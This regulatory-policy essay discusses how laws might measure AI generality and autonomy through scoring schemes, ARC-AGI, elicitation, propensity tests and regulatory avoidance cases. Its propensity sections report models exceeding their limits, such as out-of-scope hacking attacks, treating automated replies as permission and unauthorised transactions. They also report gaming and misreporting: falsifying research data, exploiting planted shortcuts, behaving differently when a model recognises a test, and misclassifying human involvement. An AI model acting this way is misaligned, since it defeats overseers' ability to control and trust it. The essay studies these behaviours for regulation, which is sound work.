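| Total | | 27 | 57 |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses definitions of AGI, points out that fixing the domains beforehand stops a system from passing by excelling in a few favourable areas. The score also leaves out autonomy, which suits a law that tests autonomy separately.

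The number of domains is still partly a choice. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten domains to a list of 16 broad human abilities, from which Hendrycks and his co-authors dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. The human list treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. If the AI list also combined them and gave its nine domains equal weight, GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to 61 per cent, enough to change its legal status if the threshold were 60 per cent.

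Grading is also open to dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but they don't supply a fixed set of questions, and they expect different people to produce different estimates. Not fixing the questions makes the test harder to memorise, but a regulator and a company could both follow the instructions in good faith and disagree about the total.

### Two systems with the same average

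A total score can hide a complete failure in one domain. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90 per cent for speed and zero for storing memories. The system earns nine points for speed, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend publishing all ten scores, but a legal threshold needs a rule for combining them.

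Suppose system A scores 50 per cent in each of ten domains, while system B scores 100 per cent in five and zero in the other five.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Domains passed at 40% | 10 | 5 |
| Domains passed at 60% | 0 | 5 |
| Lowest score | 50% | 0% |

A counts as broader if the pass mark is 40 per cent, and B does if it is 60 per cent. The right choice depends on the purpose of the law. B could replace experts in five areas but would need people for everything else, whereas A could attempt any job but would do none of them well. A high pass mark makes the test of breadth partly a test of competence, so a law with a separate test for intelligence, like Aguirre's, has a reason to set the mark for generality fairly low.

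Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages to penalise uneven scores. For *n* domain scores *sᵢ*, the average is

AGIₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *sₙ*ᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary mean. Lower values of *p* give weak domains more influence; 0 gives the geometric mean and −1 the harmonic mean. Fourati averages the results over values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 7 per cent for GPT-4 and 24 per cent for GPT-5.

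The geometric mean depends heavily on how one treats a zero. A single zero makes the whole mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number and gets 16 per cent for GPT-5. Replacing GPT-5's zero for memory storage with 1 per cent instead would give about 39 per cent. No memory test could reliably distinguish a score of 1 per cent from that tiny number, so a minimum score for each domain would be easier to defend in court.

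### Evenness as problems get harder

System A's 50 per cent could mean that it solves the easier half of the problems in each domain, or an unpredictable half. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measure this difference. They call a system fully general if it solves every problem up to some level of difficulty, however low, so an assistant that reliably does all simple tasks would qualify.

Let ψ(*h*) be the share of problems of difficulty *h* that the system solves. Its capability Ψ is the area under this curve. Its spread *S*, which measures how far its successes and failures depart from a clean cutoff, and its generality Γ are

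Ψ = ∫ψ(*h*) d*h*

*S* = √(2∫*h*ψ(*h*) d*h* − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/*S*

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. A solves everything up to level 5 and nothing above it, so its capability is 5, its spread is 0 and its generality is infinite. B solves everything in five domains and nothing in the others, so it solves half the problems at every level. Its capability is also 5, but its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2.

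The formula doesn't use domains, so it avoids having to group tasks. But if A solved a random half of the problems at every level, its generality would be 0.2, the same as B's, even though A works in twice as many domains. The metric shows that a system fails at easy problems, but an inspector would still have to find out in which domains.

One of the study's experiments used puzzles in which the solver continues a series of letters. Two programs that relied on arithmetic patterns solved some difficult series but failed simpler ones with a different pattern. They had high capability but lower generality than most human participants. A regulator might well want a measure that distinguishes such programs from people.

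Choosing a measure of difficulty is hard. In a comparison of 419 programs for classifying flowers, the most general program under one measure was not the most general under another. A company could use a similar result to challenge a regulator's ranking.

### Demand scales

Burden and colleagues' proposal for the European Commission relies on ratings of how demanding each test question is. The 18 rating scales come from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) and run from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves.

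GPT-4o did the rating. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people agreed on. As in Burden's proposal, a model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

An ability score of this kind doesn't depend much on the mix of questions. Llama answered 62 per cent of the natural science questions correctly. If an evaluator repeated the hardest of them 500 times, Llama's accuracy would fall below 40 per cent, but its ability score would still be 4.3. Neither a regulator nor a company could change the score by adding more hard or easy questions.

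The scales also allow predictions about untested tasks. If a task demands more logical reasoning than a model has, the model will probably fail, however much it knows. A regulator could rate a fixed catalogue of workplace tasks on these scales and estimate what share of them a model can do. The share would depend on which tasks the catalogue included, but the regulator would use the same catalogue for every model.

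The existing questions leave large gaps because they are all text and few require spatial reasoning or an understanding of what other people believe. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed uninformative for AI, though these account for a fifth of the ten-domain score. Without them, GPT-5 would score 62.5 per cent instead of 57. Both groups start from psychologists' categories, but these don't determine which human abilities are worth measuring in a machine.

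### Learning new tasks

A company could put fifty specialist programs behind one chat window, with software to send each request to the right program. The product might do well in most of the ten domains, but it couldn't do a task that none of the programs handled until someone wrote another one. Aguirre's definition of strong generality would probably exclude this product, because the definition requires a significant ability to learn new tasks.

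In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019), who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how different the new tasks are from the old. ARC Prize explains that if a test measures skill alone, developers can raise a system's score with unlimited data or built-in knowledge. Under this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and play a new game equally well, the one that needed ten practice rounds is more intelligent than the one that needed ten million.

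*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Legislators don't need to settle that question. Measuring efficient learning is difficult in practice because a chat model's experience includes much of the internet, and outsiders can't easily establish what it has already learned.

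The ARC-AGI tests are designed to limit the advantage of prior knowledge. In ARC-AGI-1, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The tasks require only basic ideas about objects and shapes, and people take about 30 seconds on average to solve one. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format, but its tasks combine several rules and take people about five minutes.

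ARC-AGI-3 consists of games on a 64-by-64 grid, with no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unknown environments, explains that the score compares the number of actions an agent takes with a baseline from people playing for the first time. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an agent that takes twice as many as the baseline earns about a quarter of the credit for a level. Later levels count for more of the total score.

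ARC-AGI-3 has several problems as a legal test of generality. *ARC-AGI-3* describes setting goals as a cornerstone of autonomy, so a law that combined this test with a separate test for autonomy would partly count the same property twice. The score counts an agent's moves in the game but not the computing it does between them, so an agent could be efficient with moves and still use a great deal of computation. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, governs the results. A model might therefore score poorly because it reads the grid badly, not because it learns slowly.

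The leading models scored below 1 per cent when the ARC-AGI-3 games came out in March 2026. A regulator using only this test would have classified every chat model as not general, including those that could already write software and summarise contracts. Scores have since risen quickly, and they also depend on the scaffold around the model. The test is probably more useful for showing that a system can adapt than for showing that it can't.

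### Whether scores share a common factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a common factor called *g*, for general intelligence. If AI systems showed the same pattern strongly enough, a regulator could test a few abilities and infer the rest. But then a separate test for generality would add little to a test for capability.

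There is some evidence of such a pattern among AI models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many capabilities correlate strongly with the compute used in a model's initial training. This is unsurprising, since developers train most language models on similar text, and a larger training run tends to improve many skills at once.

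A common factor describes a group of systems, though, not any one of them. Suppose three chat models score 30, 50 and 70 per cent in both law and mathematics, so that the two subjects correlate perfectly. Adding one specialist that scores 100 in law and zero in mathematics, and another with the reverse scores, changes the correlation from 1 to −0.72, even though the chat models have not changed. Zhou and colleagues report a real example, in which the factors that researchers found in language models changed within a few months as new models joined the sample.

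Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also compared capability with their own measure of generality in 13 sets of results from people, animals and machines. In nine of them, the correlation was between −0.2 and 0.2, so more capable individuals were not consistently more or less general. This supports treating the two properties separately. However, the study dates from 2021 and mostly used narrow sets of tasks, such as mazes and video games, so it provides little evidence about how the two are related in current chat models.

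For Aguirre's tiers, it matters which systems are being compared. A test of generality can separate a protein-folding program from a chat model even if both perform at an expert level. Among chat models, it may produce nearly the same ranking as a test of intelligence. In that case, a regulator who counted the two results as independent evidence of danger would overstate the strength of the evidence.

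### AlphaFold, a driving system and a chat model

The measures agree on AlphaFold only if the regulator first decides which tasks to include. The table gives rough judgments, apart from GPT-5's score.

| Measure | AlphaFold | Driving system | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten domains | About zero | A few points for vision and reaction time | 57% for GPT-5 |
| Evenness | Possibly high for proteins | High if it handles all ordinary roads | Lower if it fails easy problems |
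| Demand scales | Can't answer the questions | Can't answer the questions | Scores on 18 scales |
| Transfer | New proteins | New roads and situations | New kinds of task, from instructions or examples |

The formula measures how evenly a system performs within a chosen set of tasks, so the regulator still has to choose a broad set. If AlphaFold predicted every protein structure correctly up to some level of difficulty and failed only above it, the formula would give it infinite generality, even though it would not be a general-purpose system.

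The driving system shows how much the choice of domains can matter. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score that gives half its weight to sensory and motor ability and half to the average of four cognitive abilities: quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. Each ability scores 0, 0.5 or 1. A good driving system might get 1 for sensory and motor ability, 1 for visual reasoning and 0 for the rest, which gives 0.63. It would count as more general than a chat model with no body that got 0 for sensory and motor ability, 0.5 for visual reasoning and 1 for the other three, which gives 0.44.

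Aguirre classifies autonomous vehicles as not general. Chollet treats a car that can drive anywhere as an example of "broad" generalisation, because it has to handle situations its designers didn't foresee. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the car adapts to many circumstances but does only one job. A law concerned with machines replacing people across many jobs should measure the variety of jobs a system can do.

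### Contamination by training data

A high score on a transfer test means little if the model has already practised the tasks. Keeping the questions secret helps, but *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can still train a model for them. The developer can ask a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the successful reasoning. The secret puzzles are then so close to familiar ones that the model barely needs to adapt.

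In the paper's view, this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. In its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the grids contained only numbers and the instructions mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, but the model's reasoning still referred to the correct colours, such as green for 3. This is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC puzzles in training, but many of them are public, so it doesn't show that Google had the secret ones.

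Evaluators can reduce the effect of contamination by rewording questions, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, or by making the secret tasks clearly different from the public ones. Zhou and colleagues' scale for how unusual a question is offers another check, because a model that does well only on common questions may be remembering the answers. GPT-4o's ratings on this scale are only estimates, since it can't search another company's training data.

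Contamination makes a model look better at learning new tasks than it is, so under a law that restricts general systems, the company would be the one arguing that its model had merely memorised the test. The company also holds the training records that could prove it. A regulator could accept this defence only if the company let an independent expert inspect those records. The regulator could then repeat the test with new tasks.

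The company would also want to see the questions its model had passed, and the regulator could no longer use them as a secret test after disclosing them. The regulator would therefore need a large supply of tasks so that it could retire those disclosed in a dispute.

### Narrow products built on broad models

An airline might use a general chat model to answer questions about baggage and instruct it to decline everything else. Customers would see a narrow product, but the model could still write software or explain tax law if someone removed the instruction. A test of generality therefore has to distinguish a system that can't do other tasks from one that has been instructed not to.

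An inspector could first give the airline's assistant 200 requests from other fields. Even if it declined them all, it could plausibly still answer up to 1.5 per cent of such requests, so a user who kept asking might eventually get an answer. The inspector could then remove the instruction to decline these requests and repeat them. A small model trained only on baggage questions would still fail, while a general model would start answering, which would show that the product's settings had imposed the limit.

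Software can also give a product abilities that its model lacks. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, but a company could connect it to a database of notes about each customer. Hendrycks and colleagues, who are assessing how close AI is to human cognition, call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. If the assistant recalls a customer's preferences after six months, the customer has no reason to care where they are stored, and a regulator concerned with what the product can do would have to count the database.

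The airline probably couldn't claim Aguirre's safe harbour for narrow systems. To qualify, the maker must have designed and trained the system specifically for a limited set of tasks, and the airline only gave a general model a restrictive instruction. Denying the harbour to every such product would burden thousands of firms whose assistants do very little. The law could instead place the duties for general models on the model's developer, and require the airline to show that its restriction holds up when people try to get around it.

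## Testing the model, its tendencies or the system as deployed

The airline's assistant is narrow when customers use it but becomes general if an inspector removes one instruction. An inspector testing for autonomy has the same difficulty and must choose whether to test the model's capability, its propensity or the deployed configuration. Capability is what a model can do after skilled people have tried hard to get the best out of it. Propensity is how often it does something in given conditions. The deployed configuration is the model together with the scaffold, permissions and supervision it runs with in actual use.

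The EU's voluntary code for developers of the most capable models, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), makes much the same distinctions. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must consider a model's propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, and its affordances, as well as its capabilities. The law firm BCLP notes that the code lists the ability to evade human oversight as a capability, and "lawlessness" and unreliable performance as propensities. A model might be able to evade oversight but almost never do it, and its developer should consider both facts. But the code lists these only as things to consider in a risk assessment, so a developer can follow it without deciding whether its model is autonomous.

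### Getting the best out of a model

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance. Too little of it makes a model look weaker than it is, sometimes much weaker. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on the puzzle games, on the same day, in two harnesses (the testers' term for scaffolds). The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

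| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If the legal threshold were 80 per cent, Astra would be below it in every row for the standard harness and above it in every row for OpenAI's. The best score also cost less to produce, at about $19,000 against $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in OpenAI's harness scored 34 points higher than Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard one.

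OpenAI had found a similar gap for an older model in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and compression switched on. News reports, including one by TNW, later compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol's score came from the standard harness and should be compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent.

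ARC Prize publishes both figures because the one from the standard harness allows a fair ranking of different companies' models, while the other measures how well a model does with its developer's own features. A regulator asking what a model can do should generally use the higher figure, since a customer can usually switch on the same features.

Time limits can have the same effect as a poor harness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network and had agents try to break into it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. If AISI had stopped each run after 24 hours, at least half of those successes would have been failures. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's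 hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI described its results as minimum capabilities, not upper limits.

A test can also overstate a model's capabilities. A mistake in the simulated network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and no security team was watching for intruders. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as noting that a real attacker would still have to get into a network and avoid or outpace its defenders.

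Capability suits a rule about building or releasing models, because evaluators can test it before deployment. The result also applies however customers later use the model, and it doesn't depend on a company's promises. But the rule would treat a system that only drafts letters the same as one that runs a business if both use the same model.

Strong elicitation can itself be dangerous. According to OpenAI, in another AISI test of hacking ability, the institute disabled the filters that normally block such requests and gave the agents live internet access so that it could measure their underlying capability. The test led to 19 incidents of unsanctioned behaviour, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models. A regulator that required such tests would have to set rules for containing them.

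### A budget for "easily modified"

Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy covers systems that "can easily be made to" act without oversight, so it calls for a capability test. An American bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has a similar clause. The bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. Individuals who violated the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, so developers would need to know beforehand which modifications count as easy.

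Drafters could replace "easily" with a budget of time, money and expertise. For example, the law could cover any change that three professional programmers could make in ten working days, for less than $20,000, using public tools and the access that ordinary customers get. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Modification | Time | Cost | Expertise | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
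| Switch on the developer's own memory settings | Minutes | None | Can read the manual | Yes |
| Connect the model to a free scaffold and some tools | One day | $500 | Programmer | Yes |
| Fine-tune the model on examples of long tasks | Three weeks | $60,000 | Machine learning engineer | No |
| Retrain the model to complete long tasks | Six months | $5 million | Specialist team | No |

The law would need a separate limit for each resource, because a team with more money can often finish sooner. It would also have to specify whether the budget includes the cost of running the modified system. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's network cost $429, so 47 such runs would exceed $20,000 even with no spending on modifying the model.

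Access matters as much as money. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune a model whose weights have been published, but customers who can only send requests may be unable to. A budget based on ordinary customers would also be far too small for a law meant to guard against a foreign intelligence service that had stolen the weights.

One team's failure would be weak evidence that a modification is difficult. If a competent team had a 30 per cent chance of succeeding within the budget, a single team would fail 70 per cent of the time, and three independent teams would all fail about 34 per cent of the time (0.7³). The teams should come from outside the company, because a developer has little reason to search hard for a change that would make its own model illegal.

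### Measuring how often a model does something

A model that can hack a company may never do so unless someone asks it to. AISI describes finding out whether models will misbehave as "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what they can do. Tests under a law on autonomy might count the consequential actions a model takes outside its assigned task without a person's permission.

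Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI gave OpenAI models difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation and recorded how often they attacked software outside the scope of the task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block these actions, and the attacks reached no real systems.

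A rate like this needs a confidence interval because it is estimated from a limited number of runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives counts from AISI's evaluation. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 9.5 to 15.2 per cent. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4 per cent, with an interval of about 0.1 to 1.4 per cent.

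Clearer instructions therefore reduced the rate about thirtyfold. If the legal limit were 5 per cent, whether Astra passed would depend on the wording of the task. Even a low rate can be too high for a widely used product. At 0.4 per cent per run, the chance of at least one incident in 1,000 independent runs is about 98 per cent. A law would have to specify whether it limits the rate per run or the total number of incidents.

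A different scenario can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the test equipment. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra never did. Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's test, although both tests concern going beyond the authorised target. OpenAI built its test after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and its training had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. This training may have helped Astra more with a planted shortcut than with AISI's scenario, but nobody has shown that it explains the difference.

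Requests for permission would also be a poor measure of restraint. In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models attacked less often but never asked, so a regulator who counted requests for permission would have rated Astra the least autonomous of the three.

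Instructions supplied with a product can change its propensities too. In simulated office work, OpenAI measured how often its models made unauthorised transactions without and with a written policy on when to get the user's approval. The policy cut the rate from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent for Sol and from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent for Astra. Under a 5 per cent limit, Astra would pass only with the policy. A propensity threshold would therefore need to state which instructions the model receives, and a customer who changed them could invalidate the test result.

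### When a model recognises the test

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Sol did so in 36 of 100. The confidence interval for Astra's rate is narrow, at about 0.11 to 0.27 per cent. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high level of reasoning effort and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how the model would behave when it was not being evaluated. More runs would not solve this problem.

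The error could go in either direction. A model may behave well because it expects a grader to read its work, or carelessly because it thinks nothing is real. AISI's results would be less worrying if Astra attacked only targets that it had correctly identified as simulated, but a model that behaves badly only when it believes it is in a simulation is safe only if it is never wrong about that. OpenAI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated and then went out of scope.

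One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI agents and had Astra and Sol repeat the last part of each task with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. To check the realism, OpenAI showed another model pairs of original and simulated runs and asked it to pick the original. It wrongly picked Astra's simulated run 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6 per cent of the simulated runs, far less often than in Apollo's tests but more than the 0.76 per cent in the original work.

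These percentages cover only what a model writes in its reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models tend to distinguish tests from real use and whether they are able to. These can differ, because a model might be able to recognise a test without mentioning it.

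Propensity is still worth measuring because it is the only one of the three that directly concerns whether an agent will stay within its limits. A customer deciding whether to let an agent run unsupervised needs to know this more than how well it plays puzzle games. But a company could fairly dispute any single rate by pointing to a scenario with a different result, so propensity results would work better as evidence in a developer's safety case than as a cutoff for a ban.

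### What users let agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines agents in actual use, drawing on two sources. Sessions with Claude Code let the researchers follow a piece of work from start to finish. A random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) covered products that other companies had built on Claude.

| Measure | Result |
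|---|---|
| Median time that Claude Code worked before stopping | About 45 seconds |
| Time exceeded by one run in 1,000 | Rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026 |
| Sessions with all actions approved automatically | About 20% for new users; over 40% for users with 750 sessions |
| Runs that the user interrupted | 5% for new users; about 9% for experienced users |
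| Tool calls with some human involvement | 87% for the simplest tasks; 67% for complex ones |
| Tool calls that appeared irreversible | 0.8% |

A run here lasts until Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Run length would be a poor legal threshold because faster models finish the same work sooner. Anthropic sells a mode that produces output 2.5 times as fast, which could turn a 45-minute run into an 18-minute one with no change in supervision. The longest runs also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly, so run length partly reflects who is using the product.

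Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It contrasts its longest runs, at about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable because METR's time horizon is based on how long a person would need. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, and Anthropic benefits commercially if customers hand over more work.

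If the overhang is real, agents could become much more autonomous in practice without any new model, because customers change their settings and habits. A capability test would not detect this change, and a regulator assessing the deployed configuration would have to collect data repeatedly to detect it.

The interruptions are harder to interpret. Anthropic suggests that experienced users interrupt more because they watch for problems instead of approving each action, but it admits that their tasks may also be harder. It advises governments not to require approval of every action. Seventeen per cent of interruptions occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which has little to do with safety. The interruption rate shows that people were present, but not that they would have caught a dangerous action.

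If 0.8 per cent of the sampled tool calls were irreversible, the sample alone included about 8,000 irreversible actions, so the low average is only partly reassuring. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The true shares of calls with human involvement are therefore probably lower than 87 and 67 per cent. However, a customer's employees may have reviewed some actions later in ways Anthropic could not see.

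Anthropic also has no reliable way to link separate requests from other companies' products into complete sessions. A regulator would therefore have to get logs from the businesses that run the agents, or inspect their code as Cihon and colleagues did. There may be thousands of such businesses for each model. Testing deployed configurations rewards a company for supervising its agent properly, which a capability test doesn't. But it also gives the regulator many more things to check, and each can change quickly.

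### One model in three configurations

Suppose a housing association uses the same model in three ways. In the first, employees ask it questions in a chat window, and it has no tools. In the second, it can book repairs and write to tenants, but the software holds each action until an employee approves it. In the third, it does this work overnight with nobody watching, and has written instructions to leave any repair costing more than £1,000 until the morning.

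An evaluator tests the model, its tendencies and the system as deployed. With a good scaffold, the model can manage a block of flats for a week without help, so it passes the capability threshold for autonomy. For propensity, the evaluator counts the test runs in which the model tries to act without waiting for the required human permission, and sets the limit at 5 per cent. In the second configuration, the model does this in 60 of 500 runs (12 per cent), although the software blocks every attempt. In the third, it mostly follows its clearer instructions, and books an expensive repair without permission in only 10 of 500 runs (2 per cent). The deployed configuration counts as autonomous if any consequential action can take effect without approval.

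| Configuration | Capability | Propensity | Deployed configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Autonomous | No actions to count | Not autonomous |
| Approved actions | Autonomous | Autonomous (12%) | Not autonomous |
| Unattended agent | Autonomous | Not autonomous (2%) | Autonomous |

The second and third rows differ because an agent's tendencies are separate from its permissions. Software restrains the approved agent, while the unattended one is restrained mostly by its own behaviour. A regulator who trusted the propensity result would not intervene with the unattended agent, and the association would depend on instructions that work 98 per cent of the time in tests.

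The capability column is the same for every arrangement, so the association can't use it to determine which arrangement is legal. It could support a rule for the model's developer, such as registration before release. The deployed configuration suits a rule for the association, because the association decides what the agent may do. EU law already allows for this division. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that when an agent is built on another firm's model, the model and the system are separate objects of regulation, and different companies may be responsible for them.

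The developer might never know that the association had switched off approvals, so any duties attached to unattended agents would have to begin when the association made that change.

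## How companies can avoid a threshold

The housing association could escape the duties that apply to unattended agents by leaving the approval step on and telling an employee to approve everything. This would be avoidance, which means arranging things so that a rule doesn't apply. If the association switched approvals off and gave the regulator false approval logs, that would be evasion, because the rule would apply and the association would be hiding that fact. Avoidance is usually lawful unless the rule's drafters anticipated it.

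Companies can exploit any of the six parts of a legal test.

| Part of the test | Route | As avoidance | As evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Relabel the product | Calls an agent an assistant and makes the user responsible for it | Tells the regulator that an agent needs supervision, knowing that customers run it alone |
| Proxy | Add a nominal reviewer | Employs someone who approves every request | Invents approval records |
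| Object | Split the system | Sells five narrow agents that work together | Hides the connections between them |
| Cutoff | Stay just below the number | Ends a training run at 99 per cent of the limit | Leaves part of the training out of the total |
| Procedure | Tune to the test | Designs a car engine to run cleanly at the speeds used in the test | Fits software that cleans the exhaust only during tests |
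| Deciding body | Move elsewhere | Tests in a state that requires no permit | Claims to have left but carries on |

### New York's hiring law

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) regulates hiring software based on how much it contributes to a human decision. It covers software that scores, classifies or recommends job applicants, if employers use the output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

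The city's implementing rule defines the quoted phrase narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

An employer who gives a software score and an interview 50 per cent each therefore falls outside the rule, provided the score doesn't overrule anyone. One who gives the score 20 per cent and eight other criteria 10 per cent each falls within it, even though the software matters much more to the first employer's decisions. An employer just inside the rule could avoid it by changing the weights, without changing the software.

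*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined what employers did after enforcement began in July 2023. That autumn, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed that 18 employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices for candidates. Of the 26 companies that answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

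These low numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have notified candidates by email, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply. The sample also came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates. Because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

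One employer published an audit along with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Another said it used hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, which is lawful and may be what the city wanted. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results, which broke the law rather than avoiding it. Selective publication would help explain why only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports fell below 0.8, the level at which American regulators traditionally suspect discrimination.

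The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 per cent never reached the right department. According to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the department also did not consistently use the city's technology office when deciding whether a tool was covered.

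This case applies directly to AI agents because it concerns machine learning software and a definition based on the human role. It also suggests that a loophole and weak enforcement can each make the other harder to detect. The city received few complaints, which could have meant that employers were complying, that the law didn't cover them, or that candidates didn't know software had rejected them.

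A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 uses broader wording. It covers software whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, so an employer who gave a score half the weight would struggle to claim an exemption. Employers will probably argue instead about whether a weight of 10 or 15 per cent is substantial.

### Uber and Tesla in California

In December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the permit that California requires for testing autonomous vehicles. It argued that its cars did not meet the state's definition of autonomous vehicles because a safety driver was always present (Fortune, 2016). California's Department of Motor Vehicles rejected this argument and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber then trucked the cars to Arizona, which required no special permit (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving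 cars to Arizona after California demands permit*). Uber already had operations in Arizona and may have planned to test there anyway (Fortune, 2016).

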